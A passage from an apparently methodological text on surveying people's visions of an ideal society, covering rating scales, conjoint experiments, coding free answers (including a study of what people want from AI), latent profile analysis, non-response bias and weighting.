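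Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on a scale from 0 to 100. They wrote in their ideal IQ, with a diagram showing that 100 was average and 160 "exceptionally gifted". They also wrote how long they would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a magic pill kept them young, and could answer "forever" both times. Nine further questions, the ones that Kashima and Fernando review, were about their country and covered topics such as equality of opportunity, ambition and national security.

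Most average ideal ratings for the self fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did for happiness. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with eternal youth. Only 29.3% wanted to live forever, even with a pill that kept them young. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers capped answers at 228, the highest score on record.

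The wording at the top of each scale helps explain why answers about health and happiness differed. The highest option for health was "completely healthy", which has no obvious drawback, while the highest for happiness was "only happiness, no sadness ever", which would mean not grieving when a friend died. The happiness question therefore included a small trade-off, and many people chose less than the maximum.

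Hornsey and colleagues had predicted that people would choose more moderate ideals for themselves in what they call holistic cultures, meaning places shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions tend to treat good and bad as connected and always changing. People's ideals averaged 74 in holistic cultures and 80 elsewhere in the first study, and 72 and 78 in the second. In both studies, the median lifespan people chose if they could have eternal youth was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.

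One objection is that some people avoid the ends of any rating scale. The researchers reply that the differences also appeared in IQ and lifespan, which people wrote in themselves, and that Indonesia and the Philippines, two Asian countries outside the holistic group, had some of the highest self-ratings. These are good points, but the IQ evidence is weak. In the second study the difference was only about three points (125 against 128) and fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers allowed for variation between countries. South Korea had the lowest average self-rating of all 27 countries, at 64, and the third-highest ideal IQ, at 132. This is roughly what we would expect if Koreans avoided the top of the scale but were as ambitious as anyone else when they could write a number. It could also mean that Koreans especially prize intelligence, and results from one country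 can't show which explanation is right.

The two groups of cultures did not differ reliably overall in their ideals for society. In the second study, the highest national average was 82, in the Philippines. Kashima and Fernando give 84 for Mexico, but in Hornsey and colleagues' table that is Mexico's ideal for the self, and its ideal for society is 72. The researchers' third argument against scale avoidance is that it should also have lowered the holistic cultures' ratings of society. They admit, though, that people may have found an ideal society harder to imagine than an ideal life, which would make the answers noisier and hide real differences.

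People with similar average ratings can have different ideals. Someone who wants equality at 100 and ambition at 40 has the same average as someone who wants equality at 40 and ambition at 100, but the two would probably vote against each other. People also answer each question separately, so they can ask for 90 on freedom and 95 on national security without saying which should take priority when the police want to read private messages.

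### Making people choose

In a conjoint experiment, researchers create descriptions of societies by drawing features at random from a list. They show people two societies at a time, and respondents have to pick one. Each person usually makes several choices, and the researchers work out how much each feature raises the chance that people choose a society.

In a hypothetical survey, a thousand people rate three properties of a society out of 5, then choose between pairs of societies in which each property is randomly present or absent.

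| Property | Average rating | Chosen when present | Chosen when absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor within a week, instead of three | 4.7 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Today's pay, instead of 15% less | 4.6 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| A four-day week, instead of five days | 4.6 | 54% | 46% | 8 points |

The three properties look about equally popular from the ratings alone. The last column gives the *average marginal component effect*, which is the share of societies with the property that people chose minus the share of societies without it that they chose. Because the researchers assigned the properties at random, societies with quick access to doctors were no more likely than others to have good pay, so the 24-point difference comes from the access to doctors.

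If the effects simply add up, the researchers can also predict how people would choose between two particular societies. They start at 50%, add the effects of what only the first society has, and subtract the effects of what only the second has. Suppose both societies have quick doctors, but the first has a four-day week and 15% less pay, while the second has a five-day week and today's pay. The predicted share choosing the first is 50 + 8 − 16, or 42%. Most people would turn down a shorter week that came with this pay cut, even though they rated the shorter week 4.6. If the first society instead has quick doctors and the same pay cut, and the second has slow doctors and today's pay, the prediction is 50 + 24 − 16, or 58%, so most people would accept the pay cut to get quick doctors.

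Based on the table, if 15% of pay is worth 16 points and smaller cuts matter in proportion, a four-day week is worth a pay cut of about 7.5%. The researchers should check this estimate by including a 7.5% cut in the experiment.

An average effect doesn't show how much people differ. The 8 points for a four-day week could mean that many people want it a little, or that a minority chooses by it every time while most people would slightly prefer to work five days. Working out what a majority would accept takes further analysis, and majority preferences can contradict each other even when each person's preferences are consistent.

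The assumption that effects add up is a bigger problem for research on utopias. If Karnofsky is right about dullness, people may welcome an end to conflict in a society that still has other problems, but dislike it in one where everything else has been solved. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. With ten features that can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible societies and 45 pairs that might interact. Researchers can estimate some of these interactions, but they need many more choices from respondents than they do for simple effects. If they leave interactions out, they treat a society as the sum of its properties, which is the same mistake as adding up the ratings.

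Forced choices also don't show whether people would want to live in either society, because someone who dislikes both still has to pick one. Researchers can ask people to rate each society after choosing, or offer today's society as a third option.

Survey designers also have to decide whether respondents can avoid choosing a single future. Karnofsky imagines a world in which everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a different utopia, and can arrange to come back and try another. He finds this world more satisfying than any of the four utopias alone. Many respondents would probably agree, but a researcher who offered that option would learn little about what people would give up if they had to share one society.

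An independent researcher has proposed a survey about the world in fifty years that would make people weigh competing goals. To avoid relying on a personal list, the researcher has asked groups with controversial or unusual ideas about utopia to submit goals and fears. One planned trade-off is between restored forests with slower lives and rapid technological change with abundant consumer goods. Another is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that continued invention will eventually produce something that allows a few people to devastate civilisation. The researcher argues that if this is true, people have to give up technological progress, strong privacy or safety from catastrophe.

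Questions like these reveal disagreement better than a list of properties that nearly everyone likes. The first conflict still combines forests with a slower life, and someone might want only the forests. A conjoint experiment could vary the two separately. The second depends on the premise that privacy and safety conflict, which many respondents will doubt. A doubter may pick an answer at random, or keep privacy because she doesn't believe she is risking anything. The researcher could first ask people whether they believe in the conflict, and analyse the doubters separately.

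## Sorting free answers into themes and types

Suppose a thousand people each write a paragraph about a good society. To report a finding such as "a third of people want shorter working hours", a researcher has to decide what counts as wanting shorter hours, apply that decision to every paragraph, and count. To identify types of people as well as themes, the researcher then groups respondents who gave similar answers. These choices can change the final percentage by more than sampling error does, and they are harder for readers to notice.

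### Building a codebook

Researchers can develop the categories for a codebook, called codes, by reading a few hundred answers and noting what keeps coming up. This helps them find themes they didn't expect. They can also take the codes from an existing theory, which makes studies easier to compare but forces coders to put some answers into categories that don't suit them.

A codebook entry that covers the hospital cleaner's remark about her children might look like this:

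- **Code:** affordable housing
- **Rule:** the respondent wants people to be able to pay for a home
- **Include:** wishes about rents, prices, or affording to live in a particular place
- **Exclude:** wishes to live near family that don't mention cost
- **Example:** "my kids could afford to live near me"

The exclusion matters most because, without it, one coder might apply this code to every wish to live near family and another to none, and both could defend their choice.

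The researcher also has to decide whether an answer can have several codes. If each answer can have only one, the cleaner's will probably be coded for her wish about doctors, which comes first, and the four-day week won't be counted. A theme that many people mention second can then seem to interest almost nobody. If answers can have several codes, as in Cantril's study, the shares add up to more than 100%. Readers can't compare percentages produced in these two ways, which matters for Anthropic's interviews about hopes for AI.

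Codes also need to show whether respondents want or reject what they mention. A single code for "technology" would group people who want robots to do all the work with people who want to get rid of robots.

Once a draft codebook exists, a careful team works roughly as follows:

1. Two people separately code the same small batch, perhaps 50 answers, without knowing the respondents' countries or politics.
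2. They compare results, find the codes they disagree about, and rewrite the rules.
3. They separately code a fresh random sample. The researcher calculates their agreement on it before they discuss it.
4. One of them codes the remaining answers, and the researcher counts.

The third step needs fresh answers because the coders have already argued about the first batch and will remember what they settled.

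### Measuring agreement

Two coders read 100 answers and mark the ones that mention community. Each marks 30, and they agree on 80 of the 100.

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A marks it** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Coder A doesn't** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but two people who marked 30 answers each at random would also agree on many of them. They would both mark an answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. They would therefore agree on 58% of answers by chance. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining distance that the real coders covered:

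kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare themes. Suppose two coders each mark a theme in 5 answers out of 100, and only one of those answers is marked by both. They still agree on 92 answers, 91 of which neither marked. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16.

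Kappa doesn't show whether the final percentage is right. In the table, both coders would report that 30% of people mention community, although they agree on only 20 of the people who do. A researcher checking whether older people mention community more often could therefore get different results from each coder's data. Kappa also rises when coders share a misunderstanding, for example if both take "I'd like to be left in peace" as a wish for an end to war.

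### How coding errors change a percentage

Two further measures describe a coder's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of answers containing a theme that the coder marks as containing it. *Specificity* is the share of answers without the theme that the coder leaves unmarked.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people mention community, and the coder has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The coder correctly marks 80 of the 100 answers that mention community and wrongly marks 10% of the other 900, which is 90 answers. The researcher therefore reports 170 answers, or 17%, when the true figure is 10%. More than half of the marked answers don't mention community. This error is seven points, whereas sampling error in a random sample of 1,000 would usually move a figure of 10% by no more than about two points.

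The same coder produces different errors for rarer and commoner themes:

| True share | Share after coding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% |

Rare themes look more popular than they are because most answers don't mention them, and the coder finds them in some of those answers by mistake. Common themes look less popular than they are. The coder's mistakes also shrink differences between groups. If 10% of men and 20% of women mention community, the reported gap is 7 points instead of 10.

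Coding errors can also create false differences. Suppose 10% of people mention community in each of two countries and the coder's sensitivity is 80% in both, but its specificity is 90% in one and 95% in the other, perhaps because the translations are clearer. The reported shares are then 17% and 12.5%, and readers may wrongly conclude that people in the first country value community more.

Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them:

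true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first example, that gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10. The error rates usually come from a random sample of answers that someone has coded very carefully, so the correction is only as good as that person's judgement.

If researchers could compare this coder's labels with the correct ones, kappa would be about 0.53. Many would call that moderate agreement and continue with the analysis, even though the coder has overstated how common the theme is by 70%.

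### 1,500 answers about AI

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded 1,500 free answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. The question was about AI rather than society. Respondents imagined instructing an AI language model and described, in two to five sentences, which traits it should always show and what they didn't want to see. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, so these are first thoughts.

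One researcher read all the answers and wrote her own codes for 400 of them. The team then asked a language model to build a codebook by itself, reading the answers one after another, with tools for maintaining its list of codes. The first codes were useful and coherent, but as the answers accumulated, the codes became too broad or duplicated each other, and the model rarely corrected them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest this may be related to the way language models deteriorate when trained on their own output. The lack of revision may be enough to explain the problem, since a person who never went back to fix the early codes would run into similar trouble.

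The team switched to a ready-made list of values called ValueCompass, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They added codes for sounding human and for seeking a relationship with the user, and changed three existing ones. "Social order", for example, became a code for guardrails, the limits on what an AI system will say or do. For each value, coders recorded whether the respondent wanted it, rejected it, or had mixed or unclear views.

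Some of the inherited labels are misleading. "National Security Family" appears in the results at 21%, but its rule is to keep people free from danger or threat, and it covers answers about self-harm, misinformation and helping terrorists. "Sense belonging" scores zero because its rule was about whether the AI should belong to a group, and nobody asked for that. Respondents may still have cared about belonging themselves.

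The first researcher coded all 1,500 answers with this list. A second person independently coded a 10% sample, and a language model coded everything. The model's instructions required it to give its evidence before choosing a code and not to infer anything beyond the text. However, the worked example in those instructions breaks the second rule by justifying one code with a remark about AI that is too smart, which the sample answer doesn't contain.

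The average kappa across codes was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between a person and the model on the same sample. Over the full set, it was 0.51 between the first researcher and the model. These figures don't establish that the model was as good as a second person, because the first researcher had seen the model's results before she coded the full set. She noticed that they had made her more alert to requests for obedience, and they may have made her other codes more like the model's without her noticing. Her earlier reading of the answers reduces this concern, and the second person never saw the model's results, so the 0.49 is less affected. The sample is also small, so a value that 3% of people mention would appear in only four or five of its 150 answers.

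The two people disagreed mainly because they interpreted certain codes consistently but differently, notably the one for help, friendship and love and the one for customisation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think that developing the codebook together would have helped. Another problem was that the model assigned codes more freely than the first researcher did, so its counts were higher, but nine of the ten most frequent values were the same.

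These are some of the first researcher's results:

| Value | Wanted it | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 people (49%) | 0 people |
| Help, friendship and love | 348 (23%) | 6 |
| Usefulness | 334 (22%) | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 (22%) | 4 |
| Keeping people from danger | 319 (21%) | 0 |
| Sounding human | 131 (9%) | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 (7%) | 38 |
| Influencing users | 12 (1%) | 265 |

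Truthfulness leads by 26 points, too large a lead for any plausible amount of coding error to reverse. The next four values are within two points of each other, so their order could easily change with another coder. The error rates in the community example can't apply to every value here, because a coder who wrongly marked 10% of answers as mentioning a value would never report that value at 1%. Errors are probably more common for vague codes, such as help, friendship and love, than for clear ones.

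The coders were right to record whether people were for or against each theme. If they had counted only mentions, influencing users would have appeared at 19%, close to politeness, even though nearly everyone who raised it was against it. Counting only mentions would also have hidden the split over sounding human, which 15% mentioned. Of those, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't. Some asked for warmth and emotional support, while others found a humanlike AI creepy or worried that it might replace human relationships.

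Even this scheme loses the conditions that people attach to their answers. One respondent wanted an AI that would never sound human unless somebody asked it to. A coder can file that as a rejection or a mixed view, but neither label records the rule the respondent proposed.

### What people meant by truth

The 49% figure for truthfulness depends partly on how the codebook distinguishes it from honesty. The codebook defines truthfulness as reliance on accurate and verifiable facts, and honesty, which 9% of people wanted, as truthful words and actions. An answer like "Don't lie to me" could reasonably go under either. Merging the codes would give a figure between 49% and 58%, depending on how many people's answers received both.

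The 729 people may not all have wanted the same thing. Most just used words such as "factual", "correct" or "accurate". Among those who elaborated, some wanted the AI to gather facts from all sides so that they could form their own opinions. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group referred to science or processes such as peer review. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or rejected political correctness where it obstructed this.

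Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that people use the same word for different and potentially incompatible ideas of truth. They are right that these ideas can conflict. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked an AI about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed factually correct replies as propaganda. That user and someone who wants the consensus of experts could both ask for "the truth" and each be unhappy with an AI that satisfied the other.

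But the answers don't show how many people disagree in this way. Someone who asks for sources may also want to hear all sides. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale similarly warn that a request for facts isn't a rejection of interpretation. The people who wrote only "accurate" might split along these lines if pressed, or might nearly all accept the same answer in most cases. A follow-up survey could show respondents pairs of replies in which the experts say one thing and an unpopular source says another, and ask which reply is truthful. The share who chose each would measure the disagreement directly.

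The researchers also checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations for accuracy. They found twelve AI replies that contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are a reminder that people who want accuracy can fail to recognise it.

They then looked for differences between groups and described this part as exploratory. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely to ask for help, friendship and love. People with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans about 13 points less likely. However, the two coders interpreted the code for help, friendship and love differently, and the result for Latin Americans could have arisen if the coder missed truthfulness more often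 in answers written in a second language. These differences are useful as ideas for another study.

### From themes to types

Researchers often want to describe people as well as the themes in their answers. They might ask whether people who want wilderness also want simple lives, or whether they want solar panels and fast trains. To find out, they look for profiles, which are common patterns of answers across many questions.

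Researchers could define groups in advance, for example by country or political party, and compare them. *Latent Profile Analysis*, a methods article, argues that this makes it hard to confirm that the members of a group share a way of seeing things, and recommends grouping people afterwards by how similar their answers are.

In latent profile analysis, the researcher assumes that the sample contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. A computer tries different group sizes and typical answers until it finds the ones that make the data most probable. It then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. When the answers are categories such as yes and no, researchers call the method latent class analysis.

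Suppose a computer has found two groups in a yes-or-no survey. "Greens" are 60% of the sample. Of these, 90% want more wilderness and 20% want robots to do most of the work. "Futurists" are 40% of the sample, and the shares are 40% for wilderness and 80% for robots. A respondent wants both. Within each group, the method treats the two answers as unrelated, so it multiplies:

- Green: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108
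- Futurist: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128

The probability that she is a Futurist is 0.128 / (0.108 + 0.128), or about 54%. If the researcher puts everyone in their most likely group, she counts as a Futurist just like someone whose probability is 99%. If the researcher requires a probability of at least 80%, she fits no profile. The share of people who fit a profile therefore depends on the rule the researcher picks.

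### Why the number of profiles is partly a choice

A survey can reveal only the differences its questions cover. If no question mentions religion, no religious profile will appear, however devout the respondents are. If twelve questions concern nature and one concerns family, the profiles will mostly reflect people's views of nature. People who disagree about something missing from the survey, such as immigration, may end up in the same profile and appear to agree.

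The number of types depends on which characteristics are used to group people, so no single count is the true one. *Tackling misinformation*, a study of education and false beliefs, used data from 7,000 people in seven European countries. It found four profiles when it grouped people by how they think about the future, five when it used their social networks, and three when it used critical thinking.

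The researcher also needs a rule for when to stop adding profiles. Adding a profile never makes the model fit the data worse, so researchers require each new one to improve the fit by a minimum amount, which depends on the measure they use. Suppose a survey has ten ratings and 1,000 respondents. In a simple version of the model, each additional profile requires 11 more estimates: ten average ratings and the size of the group. Under the *Akaike information criterion*, the profile is worth adding if it raises the natural logarithm of the data's probability by more than 11. Under the *Bayesian information criterion*, the increase must be more than half of 11 × ln(1,000), or about 38.

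If a fifth profile raises it by 25, the first rule gives five profiles and the second gives four. With 10,000 respondents who answered in the same proportions, the gain would be 250, while the second rule would require only about 51. The fifth profile would then satisfy both rules, although only the size of the survey has changed.

Researchers also use judgement, often rejecting a profile that contains very few people or that they can't interpret. This is sensible because tiny groups may be accidents of the sample. But the analysis then either moves the people in the rejected profile into a larger group or leaves them out.

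The method can also produce groups where none exist. If people's views range smoothly from wanting no advanced technology to wanting as much as possible, the best model may still divide that range into three or four groups. These groups can be a useful summary, but people on either side of a dividing line are more like each other than like people at the far ends of their own groups. Researchers can test for this by repeating the analysis on a random half of the sample, with a new set of questions, and with a model that lets views vary smoothly. They can be more confident in profiles that hold up in all three tests.

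### Four utopias in four countries

*Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2023) looked for profiles in samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers report that a majority converged on four visions: a Modern Green utopia, a Primitivist utopia, a Futurist utopia and a Religious utopia. Each vision was more common in some countries than in others, but they describe the result as cross-cultural convergence and suggest that it could give people in different countries common ground for discussing a better future.

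All four visions closely resemble types in a theory that members of the same team had already set out. Kashima and Fernando start from the work of the historian J. C. Davis, who studied how English utopias written between 1516 and 1700 dealt with the fact that people want more than there is. Davis identified five types. In Cockaygne, there is plenty of everything. In Arcadia, nature provides enough and people want little, while in the Moral Commonwealth people restrain themselves. In Millennium, God or another supernatural power solves the problem, and in Utopia, good institutions do. Kashima and Fernando add Science as a sixth type. They also divide ecological utopias into a return to nature, which resembles Arcadia, and a modern green version that uses some technology.

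The Primitivist profile looks like Arcadia, the Religious one like Millennium, and the Futurist one like Science, probably with some of Cockaygne's abundance. Modern Green matches the modern half of the ecological division. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues had also written descriptions of a green utopia and a science-fiction utopia for the experiments in *Greens or space invaders*. The green utopia had clean energy, protected habitats and "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty", while the science-fiction one emphasised advanced technology and material abundance.

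This match may mean that the theorists identified ideals that ordinary people really hold, in which case the survey confirms a theory built from books. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *More Than Idyll Speculation*, took that view of the green and science-fiction themes, and cited preliminary results in which both were very prevalent in ordinary people's utopias. But if researchers write survey items with a theory in mind, respondents can sort themselves only into the theory's categories, and the match would result from the choice of items. A good test would be to ask people in the same countries an open question and have coders who don't know the theory build a codebook from the answers. If they arrived at the same four types, the match would be much more convincing.

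The claim that the visions cross cultures depends heavily on the results from China. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States share a language, many books and films, and much political history, so similar visions of utopia in those three countries would not be surprising. Finding the same types in China is more informative, but one country can't represent all countries outside the English-speaking world.

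How researchers group respondents also affects how much convergence they find. If they pool all respondents before looking for profiles, every country gets the same set of types, and only the shares can differ. A type that exists only in China might be too small in the pooled data to form its own profile. If researchers analyse each country separately and still find the same types, that is much stronger evidence of convergence.

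Items can also mean different things in different places. "Living close to nature" might suggest a weekend cottage to one respondent and a childhood of farm labour to another. Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) raise this problem about the Utopianism Scale in *Utopianism and Politics*, which compares Americans with Australians. They knew of no analysis of whether the items work the same way across cultures, and relied instead on the two countries being similar. That assumption is reasonable here but would be much weaker for Australia and China.

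Even if the four types are real and appear in all four countries, "convergence" means only that each country contains similar camps. People who want to return to nature still disagree with people who want a high-tech future, wherever they live. The similarity between countries could help an Australian and a Chinese environmentalist find common ground, but it wouldn't help either of them find it with a Futurist in their own country.

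Some people also fall outside the majority, and the hospital cleaner might be one of them. Her vision of doctors, shorter hours and neighbours includes no wilderness, advanced technology or God. In the theory, it is closest to Davis's Utopia, where better institutions solve the problem, but none of the four profile names suggests this. A researcher who insisted on placing her would probably choose Modern Green, the profile that sounds most like ordinary life with improvements, and would then be counting her as evidence for a green utopia even though she hadn't mentioned the environment.

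## Whose visions are counted: sampling and non-response

The hospital cleaner may fit none of the four profiles, but she took part, which many people with her working hours wouldn't have done. To describe what a country hopes for, researchers have to assume that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. There are good reasons to doubt this in surveys about ideal societies.

### How a survey loses people

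Researchers choose a sample from a list, known as a *sampling frame*, such as a register of addresses or the members of an online panel. People who aren't on the list can't take part. An address register misses people who sleep rough and often misses prisoners. An online panel misses nearly the whole population, because few people have joined it. A company that surveys its own users misses people who avoid its product because they dislike it.

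Researchers never reach some people on the sampling list. A cleaner who works nights may be asleep when an interviewer knocks, and may ignore calls from unknown numbers. Other people decline the invitation. In surveys of ideal societies, some of those who take part also tick the boxes but leave the open question blank. They may be tired, find writing hard, or have no ideal society in mind.

Here is how this might go for every 1,000 adults in a target population, with invented numbers:

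| Stage | People remaining | Who is more likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 1,000 | |
| On the list | 900 | People without a fixed address or internet access |
| Reached | 600 | People who work shifts or screen their calls |
| Agree to take part | 150 | People who distrust surveys or think the subject is pointless |
| Answer the open question | 100 | People who write with difficulty or have no answer ready |

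Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people sampled respond, and 40 of them want a four-day week. The researcher reports 40%, but the true share is 4% if none of the other 900 want one and 94% if all of them do. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski that allows for what non-respondents might think. This raised the error on a poll from a reported 3% or so to about 49%. Hardly anyone believes the extremes, but a researcher still needs a reason to prefer 40% to 20% or 60%.

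A *probability sample* is drawn at random, and every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The people selected therefore differ from the rest only by luck. Refusals weaken this assurance, because people decide for themselves whether to answer. In an *opt-in sample*, people volunteer or join a panel, and nobody knows their chances of selection. Karnofsky's poll of utopias, Hornsey and colleagues' study of 27 countries and the British exercise about life in fifty years all used opt-in samples recruited online.

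### Why volunteers may want different futures

Self-selection can bias a survey when people's reasons for taking part are related to their answers, as they probably are in a survey about ideal societies. People who enjoy imagining a different world are more likely to take part, and Fernando, Burden and colleagues found that such people also tend to be more willing to act for change. People who are fairly content, or who think that dreaming of perfect societies is dangerous, have a reason to decline, and they might have asked for today's world with a few improvements. A sample of volunteers could therefore exaggerate how much the public wants radical change.

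Researchers can check whether a survey's subject affects who responds by hiding it from some of the people they invite. They could invite a random half of a panel to "a survey about daily life" and the other half to "a survey about the ideal society", then ask everyone the same questions. If the second group wants more radical futures, the invitation has changed who took part. Researchers can also put a few rating questions before the open one, to see whether people who leave the open question blank differ from those who answer it.

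### How a small correlation ruins a large sample

Many people assume that a very large survey overcomes such problems. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why it usually doesn't. The difference between a sample's average and the population's average is always the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and the answer a person would give. Meng calls it the *data defect correlation*.
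- f is the share of the population that answered.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers differ.

The formula comes from assigning everyone in the population a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they didn't. The error equals the covariance between these numbers and people's answers, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, here σ and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros, which is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. It holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully.

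Suppose 80,000 volunteers answer a survey meant to represent 5 billion people, and the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer is 0.001.

1. The share who answered is 80,000 / 5,000,000,000, or 0.000016.
2. The middle term is √(0.999984 / 0.000016), or about 250.
3. The error is 0.001 × 250 × σ, or 0.25 standard deviations.

Suppose the question is whether people want a green utopia, and exactly half of the population does. Then σ is 0.5, the error is 12.5 percentage points, and the researcher would report 62.5%. This error is about 35 times the usual margin of error for 80,000 random respondents, which is about 0.35 points.

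A random sample of 16 people would be just as precise, since its typical error is also 0.25 standard deviations (σ / √16). Statisticians call this number of people the *effective sample size*. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) approximates it as f / (1 − f) divided by ρ², which here is 0.000016 / 0.000001, or 16.

A correlation of 0.001 is substantial in a survey that reaches so few people. Even if every volunteer wanted the green utopia, it would be only 0.004. In the example, 20 in every million supporters answered, compared with 12 in every million of the others, so supporters were two-thirds more likely to take part. That is a large difference, though perhaps not an implausible one for people who like imagining green futures. At the same ratio, a survey of 800 or 8 million volunteers would also give 62.5%. Only the stated margin of error would change, and with 8 million it would be tiny.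 Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong result.

Errors of this size occur in election polls. Chooi compared the unweighted results of the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed 60,000 Americans, with the actual votes. State samples of 85 to 4,222 people estimated Donald Trump's share only as accurately as random samples of 12 to 22 people would have. Those figures somewhat exaggerate the problem because they include respondents who didn't vote, but the typical error was still 12 points among people whose vote the researchers had confirmed.

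Meng's best-known example is less certain. He calculated that 2.3 million responses before the 2016 election, about 1% of eligible voters, would have estimated Trump's share as accurately as a random sample of 400. He took a correlation of about −0.005 from a much smaller poll and assumed it would hold in the larger one. The correlation might have been different, because pollsters would have had to persuade other kinds of people to respond to get a sample that large.

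Researchers can't estimate the correlation from their own sample, because everyone in it answered. Pollsters can calculate it once they know the election result. Chooi used the correlations from 2016 to correct the 2024 poll, which reduced the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both years. No election result shows how many people prefer the Modern Green utopia to the Futurist one, so survey researchers never learn how large their error was. They can, however, include a question that has already been put to a good probability sample, such as how satisfied people are with their society, and compare the results. A large difference would suggest that the survey's other results may be biased too.

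### What weighting can and can't repair

*Weighting* means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known shares of the population. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey, 800 from cities and 200 from the countryside. A green utopia appeals to 30% of the urban respondents (240 people) and 60% of the rural ones (120 people), so the result before weighting is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%.

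If half of the country's population is rural, a sample that is only 20% rural has too few rural people. To correct for this, the researcher counts each urban respondent as 0.625 of a person (50% / 80%) and each rural respondent as 2.5 people (50% / 20%). The 240 urban supporters then count as 150 and the 120 rural supporters as 300, which makes 450 out of 1,000, or 45%.

This correction is right only if the rural people who answered resemble those who didn't. Suppose the survey was online and mostly reached rural people who had moved from the city for the scenery. If only 40% of all rural people want a green utopia, the true national figure is 35%. The unweighted result was off by one point, but the weighted result is ten points too high.

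Weighting also has a drawback, because it gives a few people a large influence on the result. In Meng's formula, uneven weights always multiply the error by some factor, which is 1.25 here. The weights therefore help only if they cut the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer by more than a fifth. Pollsters usually express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, which would be 640 for these 1,000 people. But *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this figure ignores any remaining selection bias. Readers could easily mistake the 640 for Meng's much stricter measure, which includes that bias.

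The Cooperative Election Study shows how hard that bias is to remove. Its organisers matched panel members to American adults on characteristics such as gender and race, but the sample still contained too few Trump voters. The bias disappeared only when the weights included the 2024 presidential vote itself. To do the same, researchers surveying utopias would need to know how many people in the population want each one, which is what they are trying to find out. They can at least weight by characteristics closely related to people's visions of utopia, such as religion, party or satisfaction with society, if reliable population figures exist.

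### Many countries, similar respondents

In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that behavioural scientists too often draw conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Such people are often unusual by world standards. Karnofsky's poll and the British exercise have this limitation, and *Profiles of an Ideal Society* largely shares it.

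Surveying more countries only partly solves the problem. An online panel in Peru or India reaches people who have internet access and time for surveys, and they may have more in common with panel members in Sydney than with farmers in their own country. A study can therefore cover dozens of countries but question similar people in each, which may make cultures appear to agree more than they do. Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each country. If they simply average national results, Chile has as much influence as India.

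Translating questions back into English, as Cantril's team often did, catches outright mistakes but can miss a change in meaning. A German translator might render "community" as *Gemeinde*, which usually means a municipality or a parish. A second translator could reasonably turn it back into "community", so the check would not reveal the change. German respondents might then be rating local government while British ones rated friendly neighbours. Interviewing a few people in each language about what they took the question to mean is more likely to reveal this.

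Even with a perfect translation, people in different countries may use a rating scale differently. Statisticians check for this by testing *measurement invariance*. They test whether the same questions go together in each country, and whether each question is equally closely related to the underlying attitude. If so, researchers can compare patterns, such as whether people who want more equality also want less competition. To compare averages, they also need evidence that people with the same attitude would give the same rating wherever they live. Surveys can meet the first two conditions but not the third, so the same pattern could exist in two countries even though their average scores aren't comparable.

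Researchers can check the ratings by having everyone rate the same imaginary society as well as their own ideal. Suppose people in one country give the imaginary society 80 and their ideal 90, while people in another give them 65 and 75. Both groups place their ideal 10 points above the imaginary society, so the 15-point gap between their ideals may only mean that the second group uses lower numbers. This works only if both groups picture roughly the same society, so the description must be plain and easy to translate.

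### Experts and the public

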